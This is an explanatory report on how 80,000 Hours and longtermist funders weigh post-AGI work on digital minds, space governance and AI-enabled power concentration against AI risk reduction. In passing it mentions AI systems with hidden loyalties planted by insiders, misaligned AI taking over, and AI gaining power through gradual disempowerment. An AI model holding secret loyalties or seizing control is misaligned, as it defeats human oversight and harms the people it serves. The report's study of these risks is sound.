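# How longtermist funders and career advisers treat work on the world after AGI

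## What future-shaping work is, and the case for and against funding it now

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Most of the researchers and charities preparing for it work on AI risk reduction, which aims to prevent catastrophes, especially ones in which people lose control of AI systems or misuse them. Future-shaping work aims to make the future better if humanity survives AGI and does not lose control to misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests.

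The organisations that recommend or fund such work include the career adviser 80,000 Hours and three funders: Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), Longview Philanthropy, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. All four have ties to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, but the work does not strictly depend on that view. Fin Moorhouse is a researcher at Forethought, an Oxford group that the philosopher William MacAskill helped set up. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* in April 2026, he said that longtermism rarely decides which topics he would favour, because most of them could matter enormously within the lifetimes of people alive today.

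### Three examples and a blurred line

Digital minds are AI systems that might be conscious or have interests that matter morally. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect companies to build vast numbers of AI systems before anyone knows, or agrees on, what makes a being conscious. They also expect commercial pressure to make the evidence less reliable. A company selling AI companions profits if the companions act as though they have feelings, whether or not they do, and a developer that wants to avoid the subject can train its systems to deny having any. Legislators may still have to decide whether such systems can own property, refuse tasks or vote. If each AI instance had one vote, the systems that copied themselves fastest would gain most of the political power.

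Space governance means the rules on who may claim, settle and use space and its resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise it now because they think AI that can do research would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, and robotic industry beyond Earth might follow soon after. The Sun puts out about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country or company that got to those resources first could come to dwarf its rivals without attacking any of them. Outside the solar system, star systems may be easy to defend, so the first division of territory there might be permanent.

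Extreme power concentration means a small group using advanced AI to gain, and perhaps keep, control over everyone else. Dictators today rely on soldiers, police and officials who can desert them. An automated army and civil service that obeyed one person would remove that check. Insiders might also seize control by hiding instructions in the AI systems that run a military.

Digital minds and space governance sit fairly clearly outside AI risk reduction, but power concentration belongs to both AI risk reduction and future-shaping work. A coup carried out with AI is a catastrophic misuse of AI, and it also settles who rules after AGI. MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, a technical companion to his essays written with Philip Trammell, sorts coups by their results. Those that leave a future worth almost nothing count as failures to survive, while others leave a poorer future that still has some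 value. He admits that this can be unintuitive, and a grant-maker could hardly apply it, since nobody knows in advance which sort of coup a project would have prevented. Forethought's work against AI-enabled coups also includes ways to audit AI models for secret loyalties, which a funder could reasonably file under AI safety. Any total for future-shaping work therefore depends a good deal on whether it includes power concentration.

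Forethought's agenda goes beyond these three examples. MacAskill's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* also covers the governance of any project to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), the character that AI advisers should have, and AI tools for forecasting, fact-checking and coordination. Forethought's *Donate* page also lists research on "viatopia", MacAskill's word for a society that can steer itself towards a near-best future without deciding in advance what that future is.

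### Why the question is about the next dollar

Advisers and funders commonly use three tests to compare problems as different as these. Scale is how much is at stake, neglectedness is how little money and labour already go to the problem, and tractability is how much of it extra effort would solve. Todd explains in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that a problem has to do reasonably well on all three, because one more person can achieve the most on problems that do.

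Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, illustrates this with climate change and pandemics. He puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $6–10 billion a year as of 2024, against $1 billion for preventing pandemics. With governments and investors included, he estimates $1.6 trillion for climate and probably under $10 billion for the worst pandemics. Someone who thought the two equally dangerous would still have a reason to give the next dollar to pandemic prevention, since earlier donors have probably taken the best opportunities in climate work.

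Each donor adds only a little to what others already do, so a donor can consistently believe that AI risk reduction should get most of the money overall and that the next grant should go to digital minds. EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), held in March 2025 on the effective altruism movement's online forum, asked whether "on the margin" it is better to reduce the chance of extinction or to increase the value of futures in which people survive.

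### Survival multiplied by value

MacAskill made his fullest argument for future-shaping work in August 2025, in Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays. It rests on a simple model:

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S is the chance that humanity gets through this century without anything that locks in a future worth roughly nothing, whether extinction or a takeover by AI that creates nothing of value. F is the expected value of the future if humanity gets through, as a share of the value of the best future it could feasibly reach.

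Suppose the chance of survival (S) is 80%, and the future's value if we survive (F) is 10% of the best feasible future's. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* gives roughly these numbers as close to MacAskill's own view, but they are guesses. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08 of the best feasible one. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.001 to that, while raising F by one point adds 0.008. Survival work therefore does more good only if a point of S is more than eight times as easy to gain as a point of F.

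The figure of eight is the survival estimate (S) divided by the value estimate (F). The ratio falls to 1.3 if survival is 65% and value is 50%, and rises to 99 if they are 99% and 1%. Survival at 30% and value at 60% would give 0.5, which reverses the conclusion. MacAskill accepts that his argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely.

F is the much less certain number. MacAskill sets it so low because he thinks a society could seem like paradise by present standards and still miss most of what was possible, for instance by making a moral mistake that nobody noticed. The model also restricts F to positive values. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a mostly sympathetic review, objects that a future which spread suffering wildlife across the universe, or ignored the interests of digital minds, could be worse than no future at all. In that case, increasing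 humanity's power or its odds of survival would do harm.

MacAskill and Trammell offer rough guesses of how future-shaping work compares with work on survival in scale, neglectedness and tractability. They measure scale by the gain from removing the same fraction of the shortfall in the chance of survival or in the value of the future if we survive. This favours future-shaping work by 36 to 1 on the illustrative numbers and by about 100 to 1 on their overall judgement. They think future-shaping work is 10 to 100 times more neglected but 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these two factors roughly cancel. Taken literally, the guesses would put future-shaping work about a hundred times ahead of survival work, but MacAskill and Trammell claim only that it is at least roughly comparable.

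Their caution seems right. The scale ratios they consider reasonable run from 1.9 to 9,801. Multiplying the ends of all three ranges that are least favourable to future-shaping work makes survival work about five times better, while multiplying the most favourable ends puts future-shaping work ahead by nearly 100,000 to 1. That is a good reason to look into the area, but the range is too wide to set a budget from.

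They also argue that survival work may mostly save worlds with poor futures. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. People who learned that they had averted a catastrophe should then be 95% sure that they lived in the badly run world. The future they had saved would have an expected value of 1.9%, not 10%, so their work would be worth about a fifth of what it had seemed. Larks, a forum commenter, doubted that dangerous worlds are generally bad ones, because competition makes AI riskier but has also driven a lot of human progress. MacAskill replied that the argument was "a bit of a throwaway", though potentially important if true, and it probably should not carry much weight.

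### Whether anyone knows what would help

The case for future-shaping work is weakest on tractability, the subject of David Manheim's contribution to the 2025 forum debate, "...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?" MacAskill (2025) agrees, writing in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, "If the argument falls down, it falls down here".

Part of the difficulty is predicting the effects of this work. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* accepts that events this century could set the course of the future for a very long time, but finds no evidence that anyone can tell whether a particular intervention would make that course better or worse. For example, support for democracies might speed up a scramble for space.

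Commenting under MacAskill's post, Ben West used the example of digital minds. He argued that rights might protect them from abuse, but that they could soon outnumber people so heavily that people would immediately lose power. West thought preventing extinction was often among the more robust options. Another commenter replied that a world full of happy digital beings would be good even if humans no longer ran it. The two disagree about what counts as success, which research into tractability will not settle.

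Politics also makes future-shaping work harder. A foundation can fund alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, without anyone's permission. But rules on AI rights or space resources need legislators' approval, often in several countries, and some voters will have selfish reasons to oppose them.

MacAskill and Trammell respond mainly by pointing to history. A decade ago, work on AI takeover and engineered pandemics also looked hopeless to them, with very little to fund and few places to work. Research and new organisations changed that. MacAskill and Trammell suggest the same approach to future-shaping work, starting with small present-day versions of the big questions, such as what values to give current AI models or who owns the ore from an asteroid.

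The precedent is encouraging, but it is subject to selection bias, since people remember the obscure fields that grew and forget those that didn't. MacAskill and Trammell also acknowledge that the field took many years to build, and that future-shaping work looks comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away.

### Whether the work can wait

Even if the work is possible, someone else might do it better later. As MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this objection, if superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over and nothing else will matter; if it is aligned, people can ask it to solve the remaining problems. Working on those problems now would be like searching by hand for new drugs when AI is about to transform drug discovery. Michael Dickens, another commenter on MacAskill's post, thought a similar argument was probably correct, that if humanity survives superintelligent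 AI, it can leave its lasting safety to the AI. But he counted preventing a permanent dictatorship as part of surviving. His version therefore gives a reason to postpone work on space or digital minds, but not work on power concentration.

The main reply is that some decisions will be made before AI can help with them, and may be hard to reverse. A group that used moderately capable AI to seize a country would also control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. Early rules can also last. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

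Some deals are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one had won, it would have no reason to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse say it would be very challenging to get either country to believe the other's promise.

An early rule can be a bad one. The critical review warns that a space treaty signed now could be worse than one drafted later with superintelligent help. MacAskill proposes that major new institutions expire unless their members renew them. He cites Intelsat, the US-led multilateral satellite project, which was founded under interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements began five years later, and those agreements came into force four years after that. A temporary ban on sending probes beyond the Solar System would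 likewise be meant to leave the larger decision to people who know more.

These replies are stronger for some topics than for others. MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, or for technology that reshapes human preferences, because both will probably arrive late. Moorhouse thinks space deserves research, partly because of satellites and possible data centres in orbit, but said in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he does not currently think it should be effective altruism's next big cause. MacAskill and Trammell write that even after a 90% discount for acting too early, the expected value can be very high. In the illustration above, though, a point of value adds 0.008, and that discount would cut it to 0.0008, slightly less than the 0.001 that a point of survival adds.

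### Whether the problems will attract attention anyway

MacAskill argues against survival work on the grounds that governments and the public may address a real danger without philanthropists. The US government values a statistical life at roughly $10 million, which implies that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. He expects warning signs to prompt people to act on some of that demand, and thinks risks to survival will stay high only if people are badly irrational. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected under MacAskill's post that such failures are normal for anything that requires a little foresight.

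The same reasoning applies to power concentration, since many people already fear dictatorship. MacAskill and Trammell reply that very few of them work on military coups carried out with AI, so this part of the problem can be neglected even if the broader problem is not. They see hardly any latent public demand for work on distant space or the rights of digital minds. This makes both more neglected but probably also less tractable, because advocates would first have to persuade people to care.

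MacAskill and Trammell think the most important job for now is to make the area more tractable through basic research and new organisations. They advise many people drawn to the area to build skills or savings first and contribute once there are more openings.

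## How 80,000 Hours ranks these problems

80,000 Hours ranks world problems to help its readers choose careers, so it asks where one more person, rather than one more dollar, would do the most good. In its website menu as of November 2026, 80,000 Hours puts seven "core problems" in this order:

1. Loss of control (of advanced AI)
2. Extreme power concentration
3. Engineered pandemics
4. Great power conflict
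5. Factory farming
6. Global health
7. Climate change

80,000 Hours also lists six "emerging priorities": the moral status of digital minds, gradual disempowerment, "s-risks" (risks of suffering on an enormous scale), AI-enhanced decision making, space governance, and catastrophic AI misuse. Gradual disempowerment means people lose influence step by step, as competition pushes them to hand economic and political decisions to AI.

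The fuller list on the 80,000 Hours site in March 2026 has the same order, with wild animal suffering after factory farming. 80,000 Hours has since renamed the first problem, which it still called "Power-seeking AI systems" in July 2026.

In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a 2026 chapter of the 80,000 Hours career guide, Benjamin Todd calls the top three problems "nearly tied". He adds that the right person could do even more good by helping to pioneer an emerging issue. 80,000 Hours is "pretty sure" that its exact order is wrong in places.

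80,000 Hours ranks power concentration almost level with AI takeover. Work on power concentration counts as both reducing AI risk and shaping the future. The organization is more tentative about digital minds and space.

### How power concentration reached second place

80,000 Hours has ranked AI first since 2016, but for years its main concern about AI was that systems might develop goals that conflicted with human interests. In April 2025 it decided to focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, and it stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to AI. Its views on global health and climate change are now based on older research, and it warns that they are unlikely to stay current.

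80,000 Hours revised its list in June 2025 (*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 2025). It added "AI-enabled power grabs" near the top and dropped "risks of stable totalitarianism", an overlapping entry among its emerging challenges. It wanted to concentrate on the scenarios it considered most severe and urgent, and to cover cases where small groups gain dangerous control without creating a totalitarian state.

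The revision also removed three "meta" problems, including global priorities research, which studies which problems people should work on. 80,000 Hours still thought these three were very important but found them hard to rank against the problems they help to solve. Much future-shaping work is research of this kind, and the site now lists some of it as a career path instead, called "macrostrategy research", which covers the largest questions about how to handle the arrival of advanced AI.

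80,000 Hours ranked power grabs second, but thought the problem might deserve more people than AI takeover because so few people worked on it. It was unsure how likely or severe power grabs would be, and said that closer study might make them look less pressing. It also thought they might add little danger if people solved the other problems on the list. This last doubt matters most for a ranking by marginal value, because much AI safety work, such as checking models for hidden goals, would also make a coup harder.

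Rose Hadshar then wrote a much longer profile under the broader name "extreme power concentration". 80,000 Hours dates this update to October 2025 in its archive, but the audio version is dated December.

### How few people work on each problem

Neglectedness strongly affects these rankings, so the counts of people working on each problem deserve a close look. All of them are estimates, and some are old.

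| Problem | People working on it | Money | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment and control | About 1,000 researchers | Up to about $1 billion a year | 2026 |
| Extreme power concentration | A few dozen, fewer full time | One public grant round, of $4 million, plus private money | Late 2025 |
| Digital minds | A few dozen | Little dedicated funding | 2024 |
| Space governance | 400–500, of whom fewer than five take a longtermist view | No estimate | 2022 profile, since revised |

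The number of people working on space governance depends heavily on the definition. The wider count is more than ten times the figure for power concentration, while the narrower one is perhaps one full-time equivalent. The counts for power concentration and digital minds are also narrow. Hadshar leaves out the many officials, lawyers and academics who work against ordinary concentrations of power, and the digital minds figure covers only people focused on "the most impactful questions".

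Counting only the people who work on the narrow question is reasonable, because an expert on satellite debris may never think about who should own other star systems. But almost any problem looks neglected if it is described narrowly enough. Some people in the broader field could also switch to the narrow question if offered a grant, so the shortage is easier to fix than it looks.

### Power concentration: second on the list, few direct jobs

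In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar (2025) describes three ways a few people could end up making every important decision about the future. They could seize a government, for example with an automated army. They could become so rich that governments stopped mattering much. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its leaders would lose their financial reason to keep citizens healthy and productive. Or they could make it harder for everyone else to see what was happening, perhaps through AI advisers that subtly favoured the companies that built them. The experts Hadshar consulted disagreed about which matters most. She worries especially about combinations of the three, since wealth buys political influence and confused citizens struggle to organise against it.

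Hadshar gives a lot of weight to the intuition that a handful of people should not control the future. She finds the more specific arguments about harm "more brittle". One is that people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits. Another is that the damage could last, because strikes would achieve nothing if machines did all the work, and an AI-run government could preserve a dictator's values after the dictator died.

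On tractability, Hadshar says that nobody knows what works because so few people have tried anything. She is encouraged that almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful now. Some measures also look practical, such as audits for secret loyalties, tighter security at AI companies, AI systems trained to obey the law, and protection for whistleblowers. But people in charge could remove those safeguards when they became inconvenient.

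The objection most relevant to the ranking is that concentrated power could make AI safer. A developer without rivals would have less reason to cut corners, and fewer people could use dangerous AI to build bioweapons. If so, work against power concentration might increase the risk that 80,000 Hours ranks first. Hadshar replies that the struggle to get ahead could make people more reckless, and that regulation and technical progress offer other ways to manage the dangers. She thinks it's unclear whether power concentration would make the other AI risks better or worse overall. This uncertainty favours projects that help with both problems, such as audits, over projects that simply spread AI capabilities more widely.

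She also considers whether a future under a few rulers might be tolerable, because AI could make everyone rich and rulers who felt completely secure would have less reason to torture dissidents. She finds this plausible enough to weigh but not compelling. Concentration of power is also not certain, since AI progress might level off or competition might keep good models in many hands. But if one developer pulled far enough ahead, others might be unable to do anything about it.

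Badly planned work could also backfire. Detailed accounts of how to seize power might give someone ideas, and stronger government oversight of AI companies would make a coup by a company harder but a coup by officials easier. Although 80,000 Hours ranks the problem second, Hadshar thinks most people should for now keep the risk in mind in the jobs they already have, particularly at AI companies and in AI policy. People well placed to work on it directly will probably find it their best option, but those who have neither good judgement on such matters nor advisers who do should work on something else.

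In her forum post *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Hadshar calls the profile a "waymarker" and says it isn't a consensus view. Even among people who mainly fear deliberate power-seeking, some worry about the head of an AI company and others about a head of state.

Gradual disempowerment overlaps heavily with all this. Todd explains that it could happen even if nobody planned a takeover and every AI system did what its user wanted. A country that kept people in its military chain of command, for example, would lose to one that didn't. States that rely on oil revenue already tend to treat their citizens worse than states that need income tax, and states that relied on AI revenue might do the same. Todd knows of no convincing proposal to prevent gradual disempowerment.

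Hadshar separates the two problems by who ends up in control. In her scenarios, some humans always keep power, while gradual disempowerment can leave AI systems in control. Her profile also covers sudden seizures of power. But the same economic pressures appear in both problems, so the arguments for them differ less than the list's split between a core problem and an emerging priority implies.

### Digital minds: a very large problem with uncertain leverage

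In 80,000 Hours' *Understanding the moral status of digital minds* (2024), Cody Fenwick warns against two opposite mistakes. People might cause suffering on a huge scale if they wrongly decide that AI systems have no moral status, but if they wrongly decide that the systems do, they might waste resources on them or release AI that they should have kept under control, which could end in catastrophe. In a 2020 survey of more than 1,000 philosophers, fewer than 1% thought any AI of the time was conscious, but nearly 40% leaned towards thinking that some future AI would be, against 27% who leaned the other way.

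Fenwick cites an estimate that the future could hold up to 10^58 human-like digital minds, compared with 10^43 human lives, though he advises against putting much weight on these figures. He puts the chance that today's efforts will have good effects lasting thousands or millions of years at no more than 1 in 1,000, but he thinks their expected value might still match or exceed that of some work on existential risks. Anyone who distrusts tiny probabilities of enormous benefits will find this argument weak. Fenwick also makes a more modest comparison to factory farming, a cruel system that people built without ever deciding it was right.

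Philosophers have argued about consciousness for centuries without settling much, so an obvious worry is that the problem isn't tractable. Fenwick answers that some useful work doesn't depend on settling it. For example, Robert Long and Ethan Perez have proposed ways to test whether an AI system can report accurately on its own internal states. If it can, its statements about its experiences would start to count as evidence.

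Fenwick doubts that people can rely on more capable AI to settle questions about digital minds later, or to argue its own case, because an AI's claims about its own feelings could be wrong in either direction. He is less convincing on the worry that the subject distracts people from AI safety. He says that people are more likely to neglect another group's interests than their own, so the subject deserves more attention. That may be true of society as a whole, but it isn't a reason for a particular researcher to leave alignment to work on digital minds.

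80,000 Hours "sometimes" recommends this work. Fenwick wanted philosophers, cognitive scientists and especially people with machine learning experience, since he thought much of the most important work was technical. He knew of few job openings, and suggested that many people start in AI safety or AI policy and switch later. Donors could help, because in 2024 the field had few major funders, if any. Fenwick was wary of campaigning for AI rights before anyone understood the questions better.

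### Space governance: the most doubtful of the three

80,000 Hours first published Moorhouse's profile *Space governance* in February 2022. According to the EA Forum topic page *Space governance*, 80,000 Hours once called the subject a "potential highest priority area".

One of Moorhouse's two arguments for working on space governance concerns the very long run. Early rules might shape settlements beyond Earth, much as the US Constitution has shaped a country whose population has grown more than a hundredfold. Or someone might launch self-copying probes that settle a large part of the reachable universe, carrying whatever values and rules they were launched with.

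The other case doesn't depend on concern for the far future. Armed forces use satellites to spot missile launches, and a country that suddenly lost its satellites would be less sure whether it was under attack. Limits on anti-satellite weapons could therefore make a war between great powers less likely. This case is much more concrete, but it is mostly a reason to work on preventing great power war, which 80,000 Hours lists as a separate problem.

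Moorhouse expects research on debris and arms control to make progress, but he thinks decisions will be hard to influence because powerful countries and companies follow their existing interests. He suggests that governments might agree more readily about star systems they won't reach for centuries, since they have little to lose. He admits it's not obvious that this would work in practice, or that such agreements would last long enough to matter.

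Moorhouse's main objection to the long-run case is that later events could erase the effects of early efforts. AI makes this more likely. Rapid space settlement would probably require very advanced automation, so transformative AI should arrive first, and it might overturn the political order that made the rules. He accepts that work on AI may be more worthwhile for this reason, which fits his later remark that space should not be effective altruism's next big cause.

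A forum post, *Space Governance is not a cause area*, argues against listing space governance as a problem. It treats space policy as a skill, like diplomacy, that people can apply to great power conflict or climate change. This view fits the arms control work well, but it fits the question of who may settle other star systems less well, because no other problem on the list covers that question directly. Hadshar does, however, discuss a first mover in space as one possible route to extreme power.

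Moorhouse suggests that people who want to work on space governance do a doctorate on a neglected topic in space law, or take a job in a think tank, a diplomatic service, a national space programme or a private space company. He tells future policymakers to ask whether they would enjoy policy work unrelated to space, because that would be most of the job.

### What an emerging priority means for someone choosing a job

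80,000 Hours uses the label for problems that may be as important as its top ones but are more uncertain and have less developed fields. Bella Forristal, introducing the audio version of Fenwick's *Understanding the Moral Status of Digital Minds*, said that a newcomer to such a field might have an outsized influence, but that progress may be hard and there are often few roles.

For someone choosing between two job offers, the differences between the offers often matter more than the ranking. 80,000 Hours thinks a person might have 100 times as much impact in a role that suits them better. It claims even larger differences, of 100 to 1,000 times, between its top problems and familiar causes such as education in rich countries. But personal fit could easily decide the choice between three nearly tied problems, or between one of them and a promising emerging issue.

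80,000 Hours also gives two reasons for readers to spread out across different problems. Returns diminish as a field fills up, for workers as well as donors, and a person who explores a little-known problem can find out whether others should follow. But in March 2026 it estimated that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide were working to reduce AI risks, so it hardly regards that field as full.

The number of jobs may be the tighter limit. Hadshar and Fenwick both report few openings, and a reader complained in the forum post *80,000 Hours says we need more people* that there are a handful of elite roles and most people can only help indirectly. Most of the nine AI-focused career paths that 80,000 Hours listed in November 2026 concern AI safety, security or policy. Macrostrategy research comes closest to future-shaping work.

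80,000 Hours says it tries to divide its effort roughly in line with its priorities. Its archive in November 2026 had 28 items under "power-seeking AI systems", 18 on digital minds, 17 on AI-enabled power grabs and 8 on space governance. These counts are a rough guide, since older topics have had longer to accumulate material and some articles about AI carry other labels. Still, they fit a ranking that puts AI takeover and power concentration well ahead of space governance.

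### How independent the ranking is

80,000 Hours gets most of its large donations from Coefficient Giving, which gave more than £20 million between 2017 and 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*. The next largest donor, who is anonymous, gave between £1 million and £2 million. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave between £100,000 and £400,000. 80,000 Hours also says on its job board that Coefficient Giving is its largest funder.

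80,000 Hours also shares many of its ideas with the organisations around it. It names Coefficient Giving and Forethought among the advisers and researchers it mainly draws on, and Forethought says its research was a main influence. MacAskill helped start both 80,000 Hours and Forethought. The original power grabs profile, *AI-enabled power grabs*, largely summarised a paper by Hadshar, Lukas Finnveden and Forethought's Tom Davidson. Hadshar then wrote the longer version, which sends interested readers to a sign-up form that Forethought runs. Moorhouse, who wrote the space profile, now works at Forethought.

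Nothing here suggests that a funder dictated the order. 80,000 Hours put AI first in 2016, before Coefficient Giving's first recorded donation, and it published the digital minds profile when it knew of hardly any money in the field. It also publishes serious objections to its own recommendations. But although 80,000 Hours and Forethought both consider power concentration one of the world's most pressing problems, their agreement is close to a single opinion, because largely the same people did the research behind both.

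## Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures: catastrophe first, other work case by case

80,000 Hours can change its ranking whenever its staff change their minds, but Coefficient Giving, its largest funder, has less freedom because it gives away other people's money. Coefficient Giving's staff investigate possible grants and recommend some to donors, who decide whether to fund them. The main donor is Good Ventures, which the OECD's *Development Co-operation Profiles* describe as a private foundation that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set up in 2011.

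Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all causes, including global health and farm animals, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Other donors supplied over $200 million of that, more than twice as much as the year before, so Good Ventures supplied roughly four-fifths.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has said that the organisation is not a foundation and does not ultimately control how Tuna and Moskovitz spend their money. In its earliest days, staff emailed Tuna for approval. They later made more decisions on their own, but by 2024 Tuna and Moskovitz had both become more involved again, and Berger warned that their views would affect some decisions staff would recently have made alone. Coefficient Giving can therefore be unable to fund a project it thinks is excellent unless another donor steps in.

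### Digital minds: two grants, a refusal and a reopening

In 2021 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended two grants for research in Montreal on AI consciousness and moral patienthood (whether a being's interests matter morally). The first, in September, was $210,552 to the Université de Montréal for postdoctoral researchers, students, publications and workshops, according to Good Ventures' *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. Open Philanthropy's *Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* records the second, $237,931 in November to Mila, an AI research institute and partner in the university's project. Open Philanthropy filed both under potential risks from advanced AI, so a total of its AI risk spending would have included them.

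On 14 June, Berger (2024) announced in *An update from Good Ventures* that the foundation would leave a handful of smaller areas and, by default, stop entering new ones. He gave research on the moral status of digital minds as an example of a possible new area that his staff wanted to explore further but Good Ventures did not plan to fund. He invited other donors to get in touch.

Good Ventures said the areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one programme. It had expanded quickly, and said that pursuing so many different strategies had "stretched us too thin". It took responsibility for the decision, saying it was not Open Philanthropy's, and told the grantees who lost funding that the decision did not reflect the value of their work. It admitted it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good.

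That admission matters to anyone who infers a funder's beliefs from its budget. Another donor could reasonably have read the 2024 decision as a sign that digital minds research was short of money, not that the research was poor. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that the change had cost it significant funding for digital sentience work, but called the estimate speculative. Longview and other donors supported some work on digital minds in the meantime.

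On 1 October 2025 Berger wrote that Good Ventures was now open to recommendations on digital minds, a change from its position the previous year. His staff had not yet decided which programme should handle the topic, or whether to invite applications publicly. The foundation would also consider some macrostrategy and "futurism", but only case by case for now. Berger did not think this was a huge change, because Coefficient Giving increasingly had other donors to approach.

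Web searches turn up no later grant from Coefficient Giving specifically for digital minds, and none specifically for power concentration or space governance. It may still have made such grants, because web searches can miss entries in its grants database and some of its grants are not public. It could also have paid for work on power concentration out of its AI safety budget, since the two areas overlap.

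### Moskovitz's reasons and Habryka's reply

Moskovitz spent hours answering questions under Berger's 2024 post. The most persistent critic was Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. Habryka suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He guessed that Tuna and Moskovitz did not value some of these areas and worried about their reputations or other drawbacks of supporting "weird" work.

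Moskovitz rejected the first guess and at first accepted the second, adding that the harm extended to the wider effective altruism movement. He thought work on digital minds encourages people to believe that AI safety is about machines becoming conscious and turning on their makers, as in the *Terminator* films. He and others in the field worry about many other ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

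He later withdrew this answer because readers kept thinking he meant only publicity. He had less energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence to spare than money. Every area he funded used up some of his energy, and this was harder to bear where he lacked conviction. He said he was not arguing against digital minds research and that digital minds fell within his circle of moral concern. The field needed little money at that stage, and he hoped for a funder who would also do the intellectual work and explain it to the public. AI safety already kept him more than fully occupied.

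Moskovitz once proposed the obvious solution of giving a large sum to an independent body and letting it choose, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible. He gave the example of a 2019 Good Ventures grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but local critics still associated the two men. Moskovitz also wanted more say over how his money was used.

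Habryka replied that he would be very surprised if digital minds research damaged anyone's reputation much. He thought a movement that tries to control AI systems without asking whether they matter morally had gone wrong. The answer might also affect technical decisions about how to control them. Another commenter gave the example of paying AI systems to reveal that they are misaligned, which would require finding out what, if anything, those systems want. Habryka also argued that strange questions had drawn donors such as Jaan Tallinn to the movement, so it would lose money and talent if it dropped such questions. Moskovitz found that hard to believe.

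They disagreed about the method, too. Habryka said Good Ventures had in effect blacklisted certain approaches and associations, including some that served its own goal of reducing AI risk. Moskovitz more or less conceded this, saying he could not get to know every grantee and so had needed "broad strokes". Habryka had a stake in the argument, because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding Lightcone's projects other than LessWrong.

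Neither man offered much evidence about reputation. One commenter observed that hostile press coverage had mostly concerned areas that Good Ventures still funded. Another said that even well-educated friends thought it strange to spend money on the welfare of future AI. Habryka may well be right that the danger to reputation was small, but Moskovitz also had limited attention, and he knows better than his critics how much he can spare. A donor who does not want to defend a field is also probably the wrong person to build it.

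### Why the AI programme still puts catastrophe first

Two weeks after the reopening, on 15 October 2025, Coefficient Giving renamed its AI programme. "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" became "Navigating Transformative AI". Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) says the vast majority of the programme's money still goes to reducing catastrophic risks, and gives three reasons for thinking that most of the best opportunities lie there:

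- Protection from an AI catastrophe is a public good. Everyone benefits whether or not they pay, so markets provide too little of it.
- AI companies that are competing with one another have an incentive to spend too little on safety.
- Governments and civil society have been slow to respond to rapid progress in AI.

These are good reasons to fund safety research ahead of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which a company might build for profit. They are much weaker reasons to fund AI risk reduction ahead of future-shaping work. Nobody makes money by protecting digital minds, competition gives companies a reason to ignore the issue, and governments have hardly begun to consider it. A funder who prioritizes preventing catastrophe needs another reason, such as a belief that reducing AI risk is more tractable.

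In early 2025, Coefficient Giving's staff concluded that more capable models were making technical safety experiments easier, and that the field was now held back more by a lack of money and people than by a lack of useful lines of research. They published a detailed request for proposals on stated subjects, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Future-shaping work does not seem to have reached the stage where money and people are the main constraints, since even MacAskill and Trammell say the first job is to make it more tractable.

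In the same announcement, Coefficient Giving says that some of the most promising opportunities "may focus on realizing high-upside possibilities" from AI. But it chose the new name mainly to correct the impression that it opposed AI or technology in general, and the benefits it mentions are faster science, better health and greater prosperity. It does not mention digital minds or space. It called the area "nascent", left its core priorities and its way of judging grants unchanged, and said it expected to want a broader programme over time.

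Two later calls for applications fit that cautious reading. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a deadline of 25 January 2026, sought projects that would reduce catastrophic risks. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) summarises a broader call from June 2026, which offered $10–30 million for research, policy and other work to help advances in AI improve health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries. That is a substantial sum for improving life with advanced AI, but the work it would fund is much closer to Coefficient Giving's global health work than to the questions Forethought studies.

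### Forethought: recommended to donors but not a fit for Good Ventures

Forethought is a good test of the new policy because it works on macrostrategy and several of the topics that depend on it. In late 2025 it sought $3.9 million to fund an expanded budget until June 2027, or at least $2.4 million to maintain its existing plans until then. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* gives a 2026 budget of $4.1 million for about 13 full-time staff, or $5.1 million for 16. Forethought planned more work on AI-enabled coups and on the character of AI systems, and a study of space governance with the philosopher Toby Ord. It also hoped to look into digital rights.

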